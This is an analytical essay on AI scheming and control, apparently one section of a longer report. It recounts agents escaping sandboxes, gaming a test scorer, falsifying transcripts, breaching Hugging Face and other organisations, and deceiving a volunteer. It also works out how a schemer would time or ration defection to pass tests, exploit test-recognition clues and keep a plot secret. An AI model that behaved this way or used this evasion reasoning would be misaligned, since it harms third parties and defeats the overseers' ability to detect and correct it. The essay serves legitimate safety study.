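Sceptics reply that waiting carries risks for an AI besides exposure. Developers often replace a model within months, so a model that waits may lose its chance even if nobody suspects it, and its successors may not share its goals. OpenAI has already shut down the main model involved in the Hugging Face attack and, Cotra told the Dwarkesh Podcast, lets nobody evaluate it.

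The waiting rule can include replacement. If developers retire a model after a year on average, the replacement rate is about 8.3 percent a month. With the exposure rate still at 5 percent, the AI loses its opportunity to act at a combined rate of 13.3 percent a month. Its chance of success grows at only 11.6 percent a month, so waiting no longer improves its overall odds. After two years, the joint chance of still having the opportunity and succeeding would be about 0.65 percent, down from 1 percent at the start.

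If each successor had an even chance of sharing the AI's aims and carrying on its plan, only half of the replacements would end the plan. The combined rate would fall to 9.2 percent, and two years of waiting would raise the joint chance to about 1.8 percent. With these figures, waiting improves the AI's chances if a successor has more than about a one in five chance of sharing its aims. This objection to the case for waiting therefore holds only if most successors have different aims from earlier models. They may not if developers train each model in much the same way as the last.

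Nobody would retire Cotra's rogue agents on schedule, because nobody would know they were there. The agents could also try to recruit new models or tamper with their training data. But a new model might refuse to join, or report the approach. If that happened with every new model, every few weeks, the exposure rate could rise sharply. Replacement probably puts the most pressure on an AI that still needs to gain a foothold before its developer retires it.

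An AI in that position might try something with a 1 percent chance of success because its only alternative was no chance. People would usually benefit, because they would stop the attempt and learn from it, unless such attempts became so common that one was likely to succeed.

The researcher who described the window between X and Y suggested using the same pressure. Developers could try to create schemers whose aims differ from other AIs' aims, so that the schemers have no reason to leave a takeover to their successors. These schemers might take more risks and get caught, or accept a deal to reveal their aims in return for something they want. An AI would have little reason to accept unless it expected the developer to keep the deal after retiring the AI.

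## What the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face shows

The argument about patient AIs rests mostly on scenarios. In July 2026, however, hundreds of AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. On 26 August, OpenAI published a technical report on the attack. The same day, two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, both AI safety organisations, published their own findings after working at OpenAI's offices. Their paper, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), concentrates on 7 to 13 July, while OpenAI's report also covers the two months before and the week after.

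### How it unfolded

OpenAI runs its agents in sandboxes, isolated environments meant to keep them off the internet and away from each other. In May, during training, some agents received tasks that depended on files they couldn't reach. On 12 May one of them left a note on an internal server, asking any agent with the missing file to upload it. Others found the note and left their own, using the server as a message board. By 26 May agents had also reached the internet. Around that time an OpenAI team noticed both the messages and the internet access.

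In late June, agents taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit security flaws in software, gained administrator control of the same server. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert. Responders traced the activity to ExploitGym and saw that agents were using the server as a message board, but the on-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop. Late on 4 July the agents' traffic knocked the server out. The next day staff discovered the administrator-level breach and took the server offline, and OpenAI paused a number of tests. The rebuilt server came online on 6 July without the old messages, and the tests resumed on 7 July.

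OpenAI then set tens of thousands of agents to work on ExploitGym, with some safeguards switched off to measure what the models could do. On 8 July agents started a new message board and got back onto the internet. On 10 July one of them found working Hugging Face credentials and shared them. Early on 11 July an agent got Hugging Face's systems to release data they should have kept private, and hundreds of others stopped what they were doing to join in. That afternoon agents began running their own commands on the company's production systems. Less than 13 hours later they had administrator-level access to several clusters (groups of computers that work together). By the end they had run commands on 41 of the systems that process Hugging Face's datasets and had downloaded four private code repositories.

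At about 01:30 UTC on 12 July a large share of the agents stopped at once. The rest carried on until Hugging Face locked them out on 13 July.

Hugging Face reported in its *Security incident disclosure* (16 July 2026) that an autonomous AI agent system had driven the intrusion from start to finish. The company had found no evidence of tampering with its public models or datasets. It had not identified the model behind the agents, according to eSecurity Planet's *Hugging Face Discloses Autonomous AI Agent Attack*. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the day after the disclosure, but as a customer asking whether the breach had affected its own data.

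On 19 July OpenAI's monitoring tool raised another alert. On 20 July staff found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored elsewhere. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them because of the break-in. The same day Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) described the attack as apparently one of the first documented cases of an AI agent driving a cyberattack. On 21 July OpenAI (2026) told the public that the agents were its own.

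### Signals that people saw

Detection lag is the time between an unauthorised act and when the responsible people recognise it. Hugging Face cut the agents off two days after they first got in. OpenAI took nine days to connect the break-in to its own agents. Agents had first reached the internet 55 days before OpenAI made that connection, at about the time one of its teams noticed the message board.

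The agents exposed themselves repeatedly, so the delay had little to do with how well they hid. Responders knew on 27 June that agents were using a message board, but according to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents did not grasp its significance when the server failed a week later. OpenAI did not know that its agents had a victim, although it had a record of their strange behaviour, and Hugging Face knew about an attack but not whose agents were behind it.

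For the purposes of the waiting rule, an AI that people notice but leave running has not been exposed, so the exposure rate h can be low even when the agents are easy to notice. OpenAI accepts that some early signals could have led to a quicker response.

OpenAI also says that its current monitoring, which reads the models' written reasoning as well as their actions, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. Nobody outside the company has confirmed this. An earlier warning would also have helped only if someone had acted on it, which didn't happen on 27 June. OpenAI therefore now expects responders to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. That rule addresses the June mistake, but the monitoring is harder to judge. The agents in July wrote openly about what they were doing, and a defector that kept its plans out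 of its written reasoning would give the monitor less to find.

### Cooperation among copies

Wijk and colleagues found that between 8 and 13 July, about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from each other exchanged over 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them took part in the attack, including over 90 percent of the 533 already active on the board when the attack began.

OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, so no more than about 6 percent ever used the board. Most of those that did had run into a task they could not complete as intended. According to OpenAI, no model has ever solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, and 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the board came from those 198. The 90 percent figure therefore describes a self-selected group of agents that were mostly already looking for a way to cheat, and it shows how readily they moved on to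 attacking a company when others were doing it.

The agents cooperated more than sceptics might expect. One agent with an unusually large budget sent roughly a tenth of all assignments while it was active, and 9 of the 30 agents the investigators sampled had received work that began with it. Some agents ran experiments that would probably make them fail their own task, because the results might help the others. A few struck bargains, but most shared what they found without asking for anything in return, and the investigators noticed no free-riding.

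About 95 percent of the agents in the attack were copies of a single internal OpenAI research model, and the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI has released. OpenAI had trained the research model to persist at difficult tasks and to work with other agents, which may partly explain the cooperation. The copies often understood very terse messages, perhaps because they were so alike and were doing similar work. This somewhat supports the idea that copies of one model can coordinate without much communication, though the 70,000 messages sent in five days suggest that these copies still had a lot of information to exchange.

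The agents also hindered each other by duplicating work and ignoring requests to wait. One announced a risky step, gave the others about 40 seconds to object, and went ahead when none did. Another accidentally posted under the wrong name and triggered an action it had not intended.

Wijk and colleagues describe one agent that worked out that another was probably attacking Hugging Face, judged this malicious and refused to take part. A different agent avoided restarting or deleting Hugging Face's machines but kept using its stolen access. An agent also asked on the board whether it could email the owner of a private dataset, and another vetoed the idea because it would mean manipulating a real person. The idea went no further, although the investigators think the agent that objected probably joined the attack. Ethical doubts seldom changed what the agents did. One reasoned, "task impossible,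 peers doing it. We should continue."

No agent is known to have alerted a human. The investigators used AI to search about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and reasoning, and found three to six agents that considered doing so. Some thought reporting was not their job, some saw no easy way to reach anyone, and some raised their concerns on the message board instead.

The lack of any report from the 1,200 agents matters for the argument that a large conspiracy would leak. If they had all decided independently, it would suggest, with 95 percent confidence, that each had less than about a 0.25 percent chance of reporting during those few days. That limit is weak, because in the earlier example a monthly chance of slipping less than a tenth as large was enough to rule out waiting for a thousand copies. Copies of one model in the same situation are also far from independent, so their silence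 is closer to one observation than to 1,200. Still, it suggests that developers shouldn't count on agents to inform on each other unless they train them to and give them an obvious way to do it.

### Preparation that survived, and plans that didn't

Wiping the server barely slowed the agents down. They began running again at about 21:00 UTC on 7 July, and some were exchanging messages within 20 hours. The agent that started the main board that evening didn't know there had been an earlier board.

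OpenAI thinks the agents had learned to use improvised channels. It had trained the research model while the first board existed, and its later review found that training had reinforced this behavior. Deleting a file fixed the CrowdStrike outage because it removed the cause. Here, staff removed the messages and closed the flaws they had found, but the model still had a tendency to look for other flaws.

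Agents could also inherit each other's work. The agent that started the main board passed its notes to a newcomer with a larger budget. On 19 July, agents running on a different internal model found material that earlier agents had left and used it to regain administrator control of the server. Even if the earlier agents did not plan this, it weakens the objection that replacing a model erases its preparations, because a new model can use what it finds whether or not it shares the old one's aims.

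But much of the preparation was pointless. Within hours of starting the board, the agents had worked out how to produce the answers their tasks required. They had also read a paper about ExploitGym, and concluded that the scorer would check how they got those answers. Wijk and colleagues understand that OpenAI never put this check in place, so the agents could have passed by handing in the answers. Instead they spent days looking for deceptive ways to pass the check, and the attack on Hugging Face grew out of that search. When the large group stopped on 12 July, they had still not found a general method.

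Several agents also tried and failed to predict when their environments would restart. At least one urged another to try a risky experiment that seems to have ended the second agent's run. An AI that can see only part of a system has to guess which safeguards exist, and testing a guess may prevent it from continuing. A defecting AI attempting a takeover would have to guess about far more safeguards.

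The break-in needed much less preparation. The agents improvised, and in under 13 hours they went from running commands on one Hugging Face system to controlling clusters. They didn't reach their goal because they were only partly prepared, but they still did damage along the way.

### Switching the agents off

The eleven agents that the investigators identified as the attack's main coordinators had all stopped by early on 12 July. Wijk and colleagues don't know why. So many stopped together that an outside process probably ended their runs, but the investigators did not check the ends of the transcripts to confirm this. OpenAI did not yet know about the attack, so if an outside process did end the runs, it was not responding to the break-in, and the agents' dependence on OpenAI's computers disrupted their plans by accident.

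The attack continued without them. According to OpenAI's timeline, the remaining agents collected more credentials from Hugging Face systems in four cloud regions later that day, and downloaded the company's source code shortly after midnight. When Hugging Face revoked their access on 13 July, some agents seem to have taken it for a technical fault and waited for the service to come back. One told the board that its credentials no longer worked. OpenAI dates the last meaningful attack on Hugging Face to that day.

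The lock-out had no effect on agents inside OpenAI. On 19 July they gained administrator access to the cluster that hosted the internal server and read 956 stored secrets, including credentials belonging to OpenAI's security monitoring tool. The tool had raised its alert at 12:03 UTC, the agents began stealing the secrets at about 14:43, and responders started stopping the runs at 17:37. OpenAI doesn't report that any agent tried to disable the tool, but one that wanted to would have had almost three hours to try. Investigators would then have been relying on a tool that the agents could interfere with, and a reliable monitoring tool is one of the conditions for recovery that a defector might remove.

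Once staff understood what was happening, they used their control of the machines to stop ExploitGym, remove 22 administrator accounts that the agents had created and begin rebuilding the cluster. By 23 July they had reported shutting down all work involving the research model's family. On 29 July, however, they had to shut down one more version from that family, which was still running with little traffic. Nothing in OpenAI's account suggests that this version was hiding. People can only switch off the copies they know about, and finding them all took time even for a company that owned the models and had strong reasons to look.

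### What the agents wanted

Wijk and colleagues concluded that most of the agents wanted to understand the scorer. Early reports, including Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism*, instead described the models as stealing the answers to a test, and OpenAI says that the agents were looking for solutions. Among 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, 97 showed interest in the scorer, 89 in solutions or other agents' attempts, and 66 in gaining shared infrastructure or credentials more generally. An AI sorted the transcripts into these overlapping groups, and the investigators had no time to check the results carefully.

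On either account, the agents were trying to pass a test, and there is no sign that they wanted to take over. The 66 still matter because infrastructure and credentials are useful for almost any goal, including takeover. The agents often reasoned about getting past automated checks and rarely about hiding from people. Agents falsified entries in around 7 percent of the transcripts, but the cases investigators found were small tests, and the purpose was to fool the scorer.

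It is debatable whether this counts as deliberate defection, because the agents knowingly went beyond their task and against OpenAI's wishes, but in pursuit of a goal that OpenAI had largely given them. One noted, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) called their actions misaligned with the goals of the tasks. But the agents had been set to pass the test, and training had sometimes rewarded them for shortcuts.

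The evidence has limits. Wijk and colleagues spent six days on site over three visits and could not run the research model themselves. OpenAI set the dates they could cover, agreed with them on seven questions and could remove non-public information from their findings. Their remit excluded how the behaviour arose in training, how well the safeguards worked and how OpenAI ran its own investigation. They took no payment but accepted about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models for the analysis.

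Because the transcripts were so long, the investigators left most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack. They caught it making mistakes and describing agents too charitably, and could not rule out that it had misled them. Their findings on how much the agents communicated are fairly secure, because they had nearly all the messages and could trace 99 of a random sample of 100 to an agent in their transcripts. The finding that hardly any agent tried to deceive people is less secure, since it depends on the model not having missed anything. The investigators learned only during their third visit that agents had falsified parts of the transcripts.

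### What each side can fairly claim

Sceptics can point out that the agents never achieved their goals. They misunderstood their situation, disagreed with one another, and lost their main coordinators, whose runs ended. Hugging Face shut the agents out in two days. The agents were also running without safeguards that OpenAI uses in its products. In preliminary experiments after the attack, OpenAI found that using the instructions and software from those products could make agents taking ExploitGym more than 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure. These facts fit the view that controls outside a model can contain it, if companies use them.

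People who worry about takeover can reply that OpenAI had weeks of warnings about agents that were barely trying to hide from people, and still let them continue. They can also point out that hundreds of copies joined an attack that many of them recognised as out of bounds, and none reported it. Cotra's judgement that this felt more than halfway to a takeover goes further than anything in the investigation report she helped write.

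The agents in the July attack cooperated openly, so the attack is not an example of AI defectors cooperating on that scale in secret. They organised themselves quickly because they posted freely where any newcomer could read what they wrote. Agents hiding from people would have had to limit who could join and how much they said. They would probably have been harder to notice, but they would also have found it harder to recruit 700 participants within days.

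The attack is better evidence about p, the chance that a serious failure begins, than about q, the chance that people cannot reverse it. It suggests that p is higher than many people assumed, at least for agents working on impossible tasks with weak safeguards. It is weaker evidence about q because the agents did not try to prevent or undo the repairs. The two companies could talk to each other, Hugging Face could replace its credentials, and OpenAI could rebuild its cluster without interference.

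## Whether defection shows itself early enough to stop

The agents that attacked Hugging Face hardly tried to hide from people, yet OpenAI took weeks to understand what they were doing. An AI that understood the consequences of being exposed would leave fewer signs. Developers hope to catch such an AI in tests, before it can do harm. How well that works depends largely on whether the AI can tell a test from real use.

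### What a thousand tests can catch

In *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour*, Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues (2025) imagine a company that fears the coding assistant it has built may write insecure code on purpose. The company gives the assistant 1,000 test tasks. If it sees no deliberate flaw, it uses the assistant for 10,000 real tasks.

A software fault's failure rate doesn't depend on who is watching, but an AI that understands the tests can choose to defect less often, which makes a pass weaker evidence of safety. A pass would be excellent evidence if a hostile assistant defected on 1 percent of tasks whatever the consequences, because it would then pass all the tests less than once in 20,000 attempts.

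Suppose the AI can't tell tests from real tasks and remembers nothing from one task to the next. All it can choose is the probability d that it defects on any given task. Defecting on a real task is worth 1 to it, complying on a real task is worth u, and failing the tests is worth nothing. With N tests, its expected payoff is

(1 − d)^N × [d + (1 − d)u] × 10,000.

The first factor is the chance of passing every test, and the second is the average gain from each real task. A higher d raises the gain but lowers the chance of passing. Setting the derivative to zero gives (1 − d)(1 − u) = N[d + (1 − d)u]. The bracket on the right equals 1 − (1 − d)(1 − u), so (1 − d)(1 − u) must equal N/(N + 1), and

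d = 1 − N / [(N + 1)(1 − u)].

Kovařík and colleagues give this formula. If the AI sees no value in complying, u is 0 and the best d for 1,000 tests is 1/1001, which they round to 1/1000. Testing then catches the AI about 63 percent of the time. If it passes every test, it defects on about 10 of the 10,000 real tasks.

More tests would reduce the harm without catching more AIs. With 10,000 tests, the AI would lower d to about 1 in 10,000 and defect about once in real use, but it would still have about a 63 percent chance of being caught. A pass is also much weaker evidence than it first seemed. A company that was 50 percent suspicious of its assistant at the start should still be about 27 percent suspicious after 1,000 clean tests.

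The formula also implies, though the paper doesn't spell this out, that the AI never defects if complying is worth more than 1/1001 as much as defecting, because d would have to be negative. Even a slight interest in ordinary work would be enough to prevent defection. But an AI that wanted power later would also value staying in use, and its test results would look just as clean.

The model also counts every defection equally. If one successful defection instead gives the AI everything it wants, its best d is about 1 in 4,200. Testing then catches the AI only about 21 percent of the time, and the AI defects successfully about 72 percent of the time. This version fits a takeover attempt better than the original, although it leaves out any monitoring after the tests end.

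### When an AI can recognise a test

An AI that always recognises tests can comply in all of them and defect afterwards, so its test results are no evidence of how it will behave in use. Passing tests this way does not require reasoning. Kovařík and colleagues mention researchers who evolved simulated organisms and tried to prevent fast reproduction by checking the rate at certain times. The organisms evolved to reproduce slowly during the checks and quickly the rest of the time.

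An AI may need to recognise only a few situations to avoid being caught. In another version of the model, the AI usually can't tell whether it is being tested, but it sometimes sees a clue that could appear only in a test or only in real use. If clues of real use are common enough, the AI does best to comply until it sees one, so extra tests never catch it. If clues appear mainly in tests, a task without a clue is probably real. The AI then does best to defect when it sees no clue, which gives testers some chance of catching it in a test that has no clue.

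Even rare clues can let the AI evade detection. Suppose tests contain no clues and the AI sees no value in complying. The algebra is then the same as before, with u replaced by the share of real tasks that contain a clue. Once that share exceeds 1 in 1,001, the AI defects only when it sees a clue, so 1,000 tests catch nothing. If one in 500 real tasks contains a clue, the AI could defect about 20 times in 10,000 real tasks without risking a failed test.

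An AI could wait to defect until it sees a signal that testers cannot fake. Carlsmith's *Scheming AIs* (2023) repeats Christiano's example of an AI that behaves well until it sees the factors of RSA-2048, a number far too large for anyone to factor today.

Testers also have to recognise harm. If the AI can do some damage that passes for an honest mistake, it has no reason to comply fully even when it thinks it is in a test. Kovařík and colleagues therefore warn against concluding that a company could make harm as small as it likes just by adding tests.

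The latest measurements suggest that models recognise tests fairly well. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, collected 413 records of tests and 333 of real use, and asked 12 models to tell them apart. They scored each model by the chance that it would rate a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen real session, so guessing would score 0.5. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89. For OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, the company's newest model scored higher than its older ones.

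The scores measure whether a model can spot a test when asked. In ordinary use, it might never consider the question, or might not act on the answer. Researchers can look for signs in a model's written reasoning that it suspects a test, but Li and colleagues treat such evidence as a lower bound, since a model can recognise a test without writing that it has. Questions that suited one model also worked poorly on others, which lowered some scores by up to 0.08.

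An average score also doesn't measure how often real use contains a clue that proves it isn't a test, which is the quantity that matters most in the theory. A model that scored 0.76 would make many mistakes, but it could still defeat the tests if it recognized one real task in 500 as real with certainty. Claude Opus 4.6, which had the top score, is also older than the Anthropic models involved in this year's incidents.

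### Why a schemer might avoid small misdeeds

Before an AI is strong enough to take over, it could weaken people's defences, which Carlsmith calls early undermining. The AI might leave security flaws in its developer's code for a later escape, or do safety research that it knows will fail. It might also hide its abilities by deliberately doing badly on a test, which researchers call sandbagging.

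Carlsmith thinks that a schemer might do nothing wrong until it was extremely confident that nobody would catch it. If people caught it, they could show doubters a case of scheming that nobody had created on purpose. They could also study the model closely and vary the circumstances to learn what had produced the behaviour. While people were setting traps, such as fake chances to escape, the schemer would struggle to become confident enough to act.

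Suppose an AI has a 10 percent chance of eventually taking over, and a small act of sabotage would raise this to 11 percent. If the act also carries a 10 percent risk of exposure that ends its plans, its overall chance falls to 9.9 percent. The sabotage makes sense only if the risk of exposure is below about 9 percent. If the AI's starting chance were higher, the same one-point gain would justify less risk.

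This caution is partly good for people. A deterred schemer wouldn't plant flaws or spoil research, and its developers could get a lot of useful work from it, including work on AI safety. However, they would also get fewer warnings. Carlsmith writes that the best evidence of naturally arising scheming would be catching a schemer in the wild, but schemers work against efforts to catch them. People who saw no early undermining couldn't tell whether their AIs were loyal or cautious. The deterrence also might not last, because under the waiting rule described earlier, an AI's caution can end when its chances improve.

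Carlsmith also discusses what he calls honest tests, in which testers truthfully offer an AI something it wants in return for showing how it would misbehave. This should work on an AI that cares only about its score on the current task, since testers can offer it a high score. It is less reliable with a schemer, because testers don't know what the schemer wants, and it may expect to get much more by staying hidden.

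### How long recent incidents went unnoticed

Several cases came to light in 2026 in which AI agents had broken into real systems or targeted real people. One involved a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance. Others were discovered at Anthropic, Google and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. The table shows how long the organisation running the AI took to detect each case.

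| Incident | Unauthorised acts | Recognition | Detection lag | Public disclosure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI agent in the Medicare portal | 19 June | By 12 August | Up to 54 days | 23 September |
| Anthropic models in three organisations' systems | From April | 23–24 July | 12 to 16 weeks for the earliest | 30 July |
| Google model in three companies' systems | May | Late July | 8 to 13 weeks | 18 September |
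| Agents in AISI's tests | 25–28 July | 28 July | Up to 3 days | 4 August |

Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs the Medicare case from documents tabled in Australia's parliament. OpenAI had asked an agent to research medical spending, and the agent broke into the portal and retrieved data that wasn't public. OpenAI says it found no evidence that the agent accessed personal information. It had recorded the breach internally by 12 August, after reviewing billions of agent runs, but didn't email the responsible agency until 10 September. It sent the email to an address meant for tips from the public, and staff saw it a day later, 84 days after the breach and about 30 days after OpenAI had recorded it. SBS News' *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (2026) carried the prime minister's announcement on 23 September.

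The Hugging Face attack prompted Anthropic to review its own cybersecurity test runs. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the review began on 23 July, two days after OpenAI announced that the attacking agents were its own. The review covered 141,006 runs and found six in which Claude models had broken into the systems of three organisations. Anthropic had identified all three incidents by 24 July. The two affected organisations it managed to reach had not noticed the break-ins.

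Google learned of its breaches from Irregular, the security firm that ran the tests, according to The Business Times' *Google joins OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta in disclosing AI hacks*. Irregular says that breaches at Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta were part of one issue. Test systems that should have been sealed off from the internet could reach it. Constantin (2026), in *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart*, argues that one badly configured test environment is a supplier-management problem, whereas four independent escapes would have been evidence about what models can do. The Anthropic and Google rows are therefore closer to one observation than two.

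Of the four organisations in the table, only AISI caught the activity while it was happening. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes 122 runs of a hacking exercise on simulated networks, in which agents had internet access. In 10 runs, agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions against real people or organisations. On 28 July the security team noticed unusual data leaving a test system, and AISI ended every run within an hour. But the alert came from general security monitoring, up to three days after the first of these actions, because AISI was not monitoring the exercise itself.

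Despite the long lags, Anthropic needed about a day to find the acts once it searched. The runs had left records, but nobody had yet read them for this purpose. This supports the sceptics, since an AI that gets away with something today may still be exposed when somebody reads the logs. But exposure may come too late, because a defector that worked as fast as the Hugging Face agents could do a lot of damage in 54 days.

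There is little sign that any of these AIs were schemers. Anthropic found no model pursuing a goal of its own. Its models' instructions said that they were in a simulation without internet access, and they mostly assumed the real systems were part of the exercise. One model, Mythos 5, reasoned that publishing a malicious software package would be wrong on the real internet, but then decided it was in a simulation, partly because the systems' calendars showed the year 2026. It published the package, which ran on 15 real systems. A schemer that misjudged its surroundings this badly could easily expose itself, although in this case the instructions had misled the models.

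AISI's most serious case involved more deliberate deception. An agent running on Mythos 5 invented people to pressure a volunteer into accepting malicious code into a public software project. When someone challenged the code, the agent tried to make its earlier activity look harmless. The volunteer rejected the code. AISI can't yet say how far the agent believed it was in a fictional scenario, but the agent was trying to complete its assigned task and did not attack AISI's own systems.

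### What people did once they knew

Exposure deters an AI only if people act on it. AISI cut its staff's access to the most capable models, began auditing past tests for similar behaviour, and is introducing monitoring that can block an agent's actions as they happen. Anthropic stopped all its cyber evaluations on the day its review began. The OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), an AI-generated summary, adds that the company temporarily halted some training, tightened its security and reorganised. OpenAI had already shut down work on the family of models behind most of the Hugging Face attack.

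In Australia, the agency took the Medicare portal offline on 15 September, five days after OpenAI's email. The prime minister later announced a taskforce and an urgent review, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Agent Hacked Australian Medicare Portal, Says Report*.

The Tribune's *Google’s Gemini breaks out of test environment to hack three external firms* reports that Google informed the victims and federal authorities but told the public only after The Wall Street Journal asked. Google thought public disclosure was unnecessary because the model had done no damage and had stopped once it identified the systems as real. Critics replied that breaking into outside companies was a serious containment failure regardless of what happened next.

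The events of July also suggest that one AI's carelessness can expose others. OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic's review, and Anthropic told Irregular on 27 July what it had found. Irregular says it informed the developers concerned in late July, so Google may have learned of its breaches partly because of an attack by another company's agents. A patient AI can't control this risk, since people may start searching old records after somebody else's mistake. But the searches spread because OpenAI and Anthropic published within days what they knew. If both had kept quiet, as Google did until September, other companies would have had less reason to look.

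Most of the lasting changes are to the models' surroundings, such as monitoring and internet access. That makes sense when a badly configured test is largely to blame. But if people mistook a real defection for a configuration error, they might fix the test and keep using the defecting model.

Carlsmith warns that simply training away the behaviour a test has revealed may teach the model to be more careful about showing it. Kovařík and colleagues cite a case in which OpenAI penalised a model for deceptive reasoning, and the model eventually learned to hide signs of it and kept misbehaving.

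### What the exposed cases leave out

The defectors that people catch are likely to be the least careful ones. Suppose there are 100 careless defectors and 100 careful ones, and people catch 90 percent of the careless and 5 percent of the careful. Then 90 of the 95 caught would be careless, while 95 of the 105 still at large would be careful. People who looked only at the caught cases might wrongly conclude that defectors are nearly always careless. If AIs could hide defection only above some level of capability, as in the window between X and Y, the caught cases would be even weaker evidence about the rest.

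The detection lags have a similar bias because the table can't include acts that nobody has discovered. The usual lag for all unauthorised acts is therefore probably longer than in the recorded cases.

Searching every record, as Anthropic did for one group of tests, removes part of the bias because it doesn't depend on an alarm going off, but reviewers still find only what they can recognise. A second, independent review would help estimate how many cases the first one missed. If one review found 20 cases and another found 15, with 10 in common, the usual estimate would be 20 × 15 ÷ 10, or 30 cases in total. The two reviews would have found 25 of them and missed about five. METR's planned reviews of the Anthropic and AISI incidents could provide such a comparison if its reviewers searched the full records without first seeing the earlier findings. The estimate would be too low, however, if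 careful AIs escaped both reviews for the same reason.

*Scheming in the wild* (2026) uses publicly available information to find real cases of AIs acting covertly against people's intentions. It also treats open misbehaviour as a possible early signal of scheming. Such a search could find behaviour in ordinary use that laboratory tests never produce, but only if somebody has noticed it and made it public.

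Researchers can also try to stop a model from recognising tests. Li and colleagues cite experiments in which suppressing the internal signals linked to evaluation awareness changed models' safety-related behaviour. If a model behaves worse with those signals suppressed, its ordinary test results probably made it look safer than it is, though the suppression might also have changed something else.

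Testers could estimate how many schemers they miss by training some models to scheme and counting how many an independent team catches. If the team caught 6 out of 10, finding no scheming in an ordinary model would deserve much less trust than if it caught all 10. The trained models would have to be as careful as the schemers people worry about, which is hard to arrange. Carlsmith also points out that experiments with artificially created schemers may not show how often scheming arises naturally.

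## Whether AI systems could coordinate without being detected

An AI that works alone can be exposed only by its own behaviour, but one that needs help from other systems also relies on them to keep quiet and to act at the right time. Human plots often fail because someone talks or mistimes their part. Whether AI plots would fail in the same way depends largely on how alike the AIs are.

### Why human plots leak

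Suppose each member of a plot independently has a 1 percent chance of reporting it. A plot with n members then stays secret with probability 0.99ⁿ. This probability is about 90 percent for ten members, 37 percent for 100 and 0.1 percent for 700, which is roughly how many agents joined the attack on Hugging Face. A plot of 700 would have at least an even chance of staying secret only if each member's chance of reporting it were below about 1 in 1,000.

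Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, tried to estimate from real cases how often people leak. He assumed that a single leak, deliberate or accidental, exposes the whole conspiracy. If each of N members has a probability p of leaking in a year, his model puts the yearly failure rate at φ = 1 − (1 − p)^N. The chance that the conspiracy has failed after t years is then

L = 1 − e^(−φt).

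Grimes estimated p from three secrets that insiders had exposed. He assumed that each had at least an even chance of coming out by the time it did.

| Case | Most people who could have known | Years before exposure | Estimated leaks per million people per year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PRISM, a surveillance programme of the US National Security Agency (NSA) | 30,000 | 6 | 4.1 |
| The Tuskegee study, which withheld penicillin from Black men with syphilis | 6,700 | 25 | 4.2 |
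| Unsound forensic work at the FBI | 500 | 6 | 245 |

At the lowest of these rates, a conspiracy of about 2,500 people has a 5 percent chance of failing within five years. For the risk to stay that low over ten years, the conspiracy could have only about 1,250 members.

These rates are much lower than the 1 percent in the first example, but they are rough. Grimes counted the NSA's entire staff, most of whom probably knew nothing about PRISM, and this makes p too low. He also acknowledged that using only exposed conspiracies might make p too high. The rates also differ widely across the three cases. A plot of 700 people would have about a 1 percent chance of leaking within five years at the lowest rate and about 55 percent at the highest.

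The model also has two mathematical problems. Because φ can't exceed 1, even a conspiracy of billions would take three years to reach a 95 percent chance of exposure, so the model is a poor guide to an AI plot that might last days. Some of the 2016 curves also fall as conspirators die, even though the chance that a secret has already come out can't go down. Grimes's later paper, *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories*, fixes the second problem by adding up the risk over time.

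Even if nobody leaks, the members of a plot still have to act together. In a military coup, an officer may gain by backing the winners or go to prison for backing the losers, so each officer tries to guess what the others will do. The plotters want few people to know beforehand, but they need many to join on the day. They can manage this by seizing a broadcaster and announcing that the coup has already succeeded, which gives every officer the same reason to expect the others to go along.

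Game theorists study this kind of problem with a game called the stag hunt. A player who hunts the stag gets a large reward, but only if enough others hunt it too. A player who hunts a hare gets a smaller reward for certain.

### What changes when the plotters are copies

PRISM, a US surveillance program, became public because one contractor among tens of thousands of people, Edward Snowden, leaked documents about it. Any large group of people is likely to include someone who is unusually principled, resentful or careless. Copies of one AI model may lack this variety, because they have the same training and may share the same disposition to report a plot or keep quiet.

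As with the hurdles a defector has to pass, the chance of detection depends heavily on whether the outcomes for different potential informers are independent. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, calculate that ten safety techniques that each fail 10 percent of the time would all fail together one time in ten billion if their failures were independent, but 10 percent of the time if they always failed in the same conditions. The same arithmetic applies to potential informers, since they are also a safeguard.

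The table gives the chance that a plot stays secret when the average chance of reporting is 1 percent. In the middle column, either none of the model's copies ever report or each copy reports 2 percent of the time, and the two cases are equally likely.

| Members | Independent decisions | Partly shared disposition | Identical decisions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 90% | 91% | 99% |
| 100 | 37% | 57% | 99% |
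| 700 | 0.1% | 50% | 99% |

Similarity between members hardly affects the risk of detection in a group of ten, but it almost entirely determines the risk in a group of 700, because adding copies of a model that never reports adds no risk.

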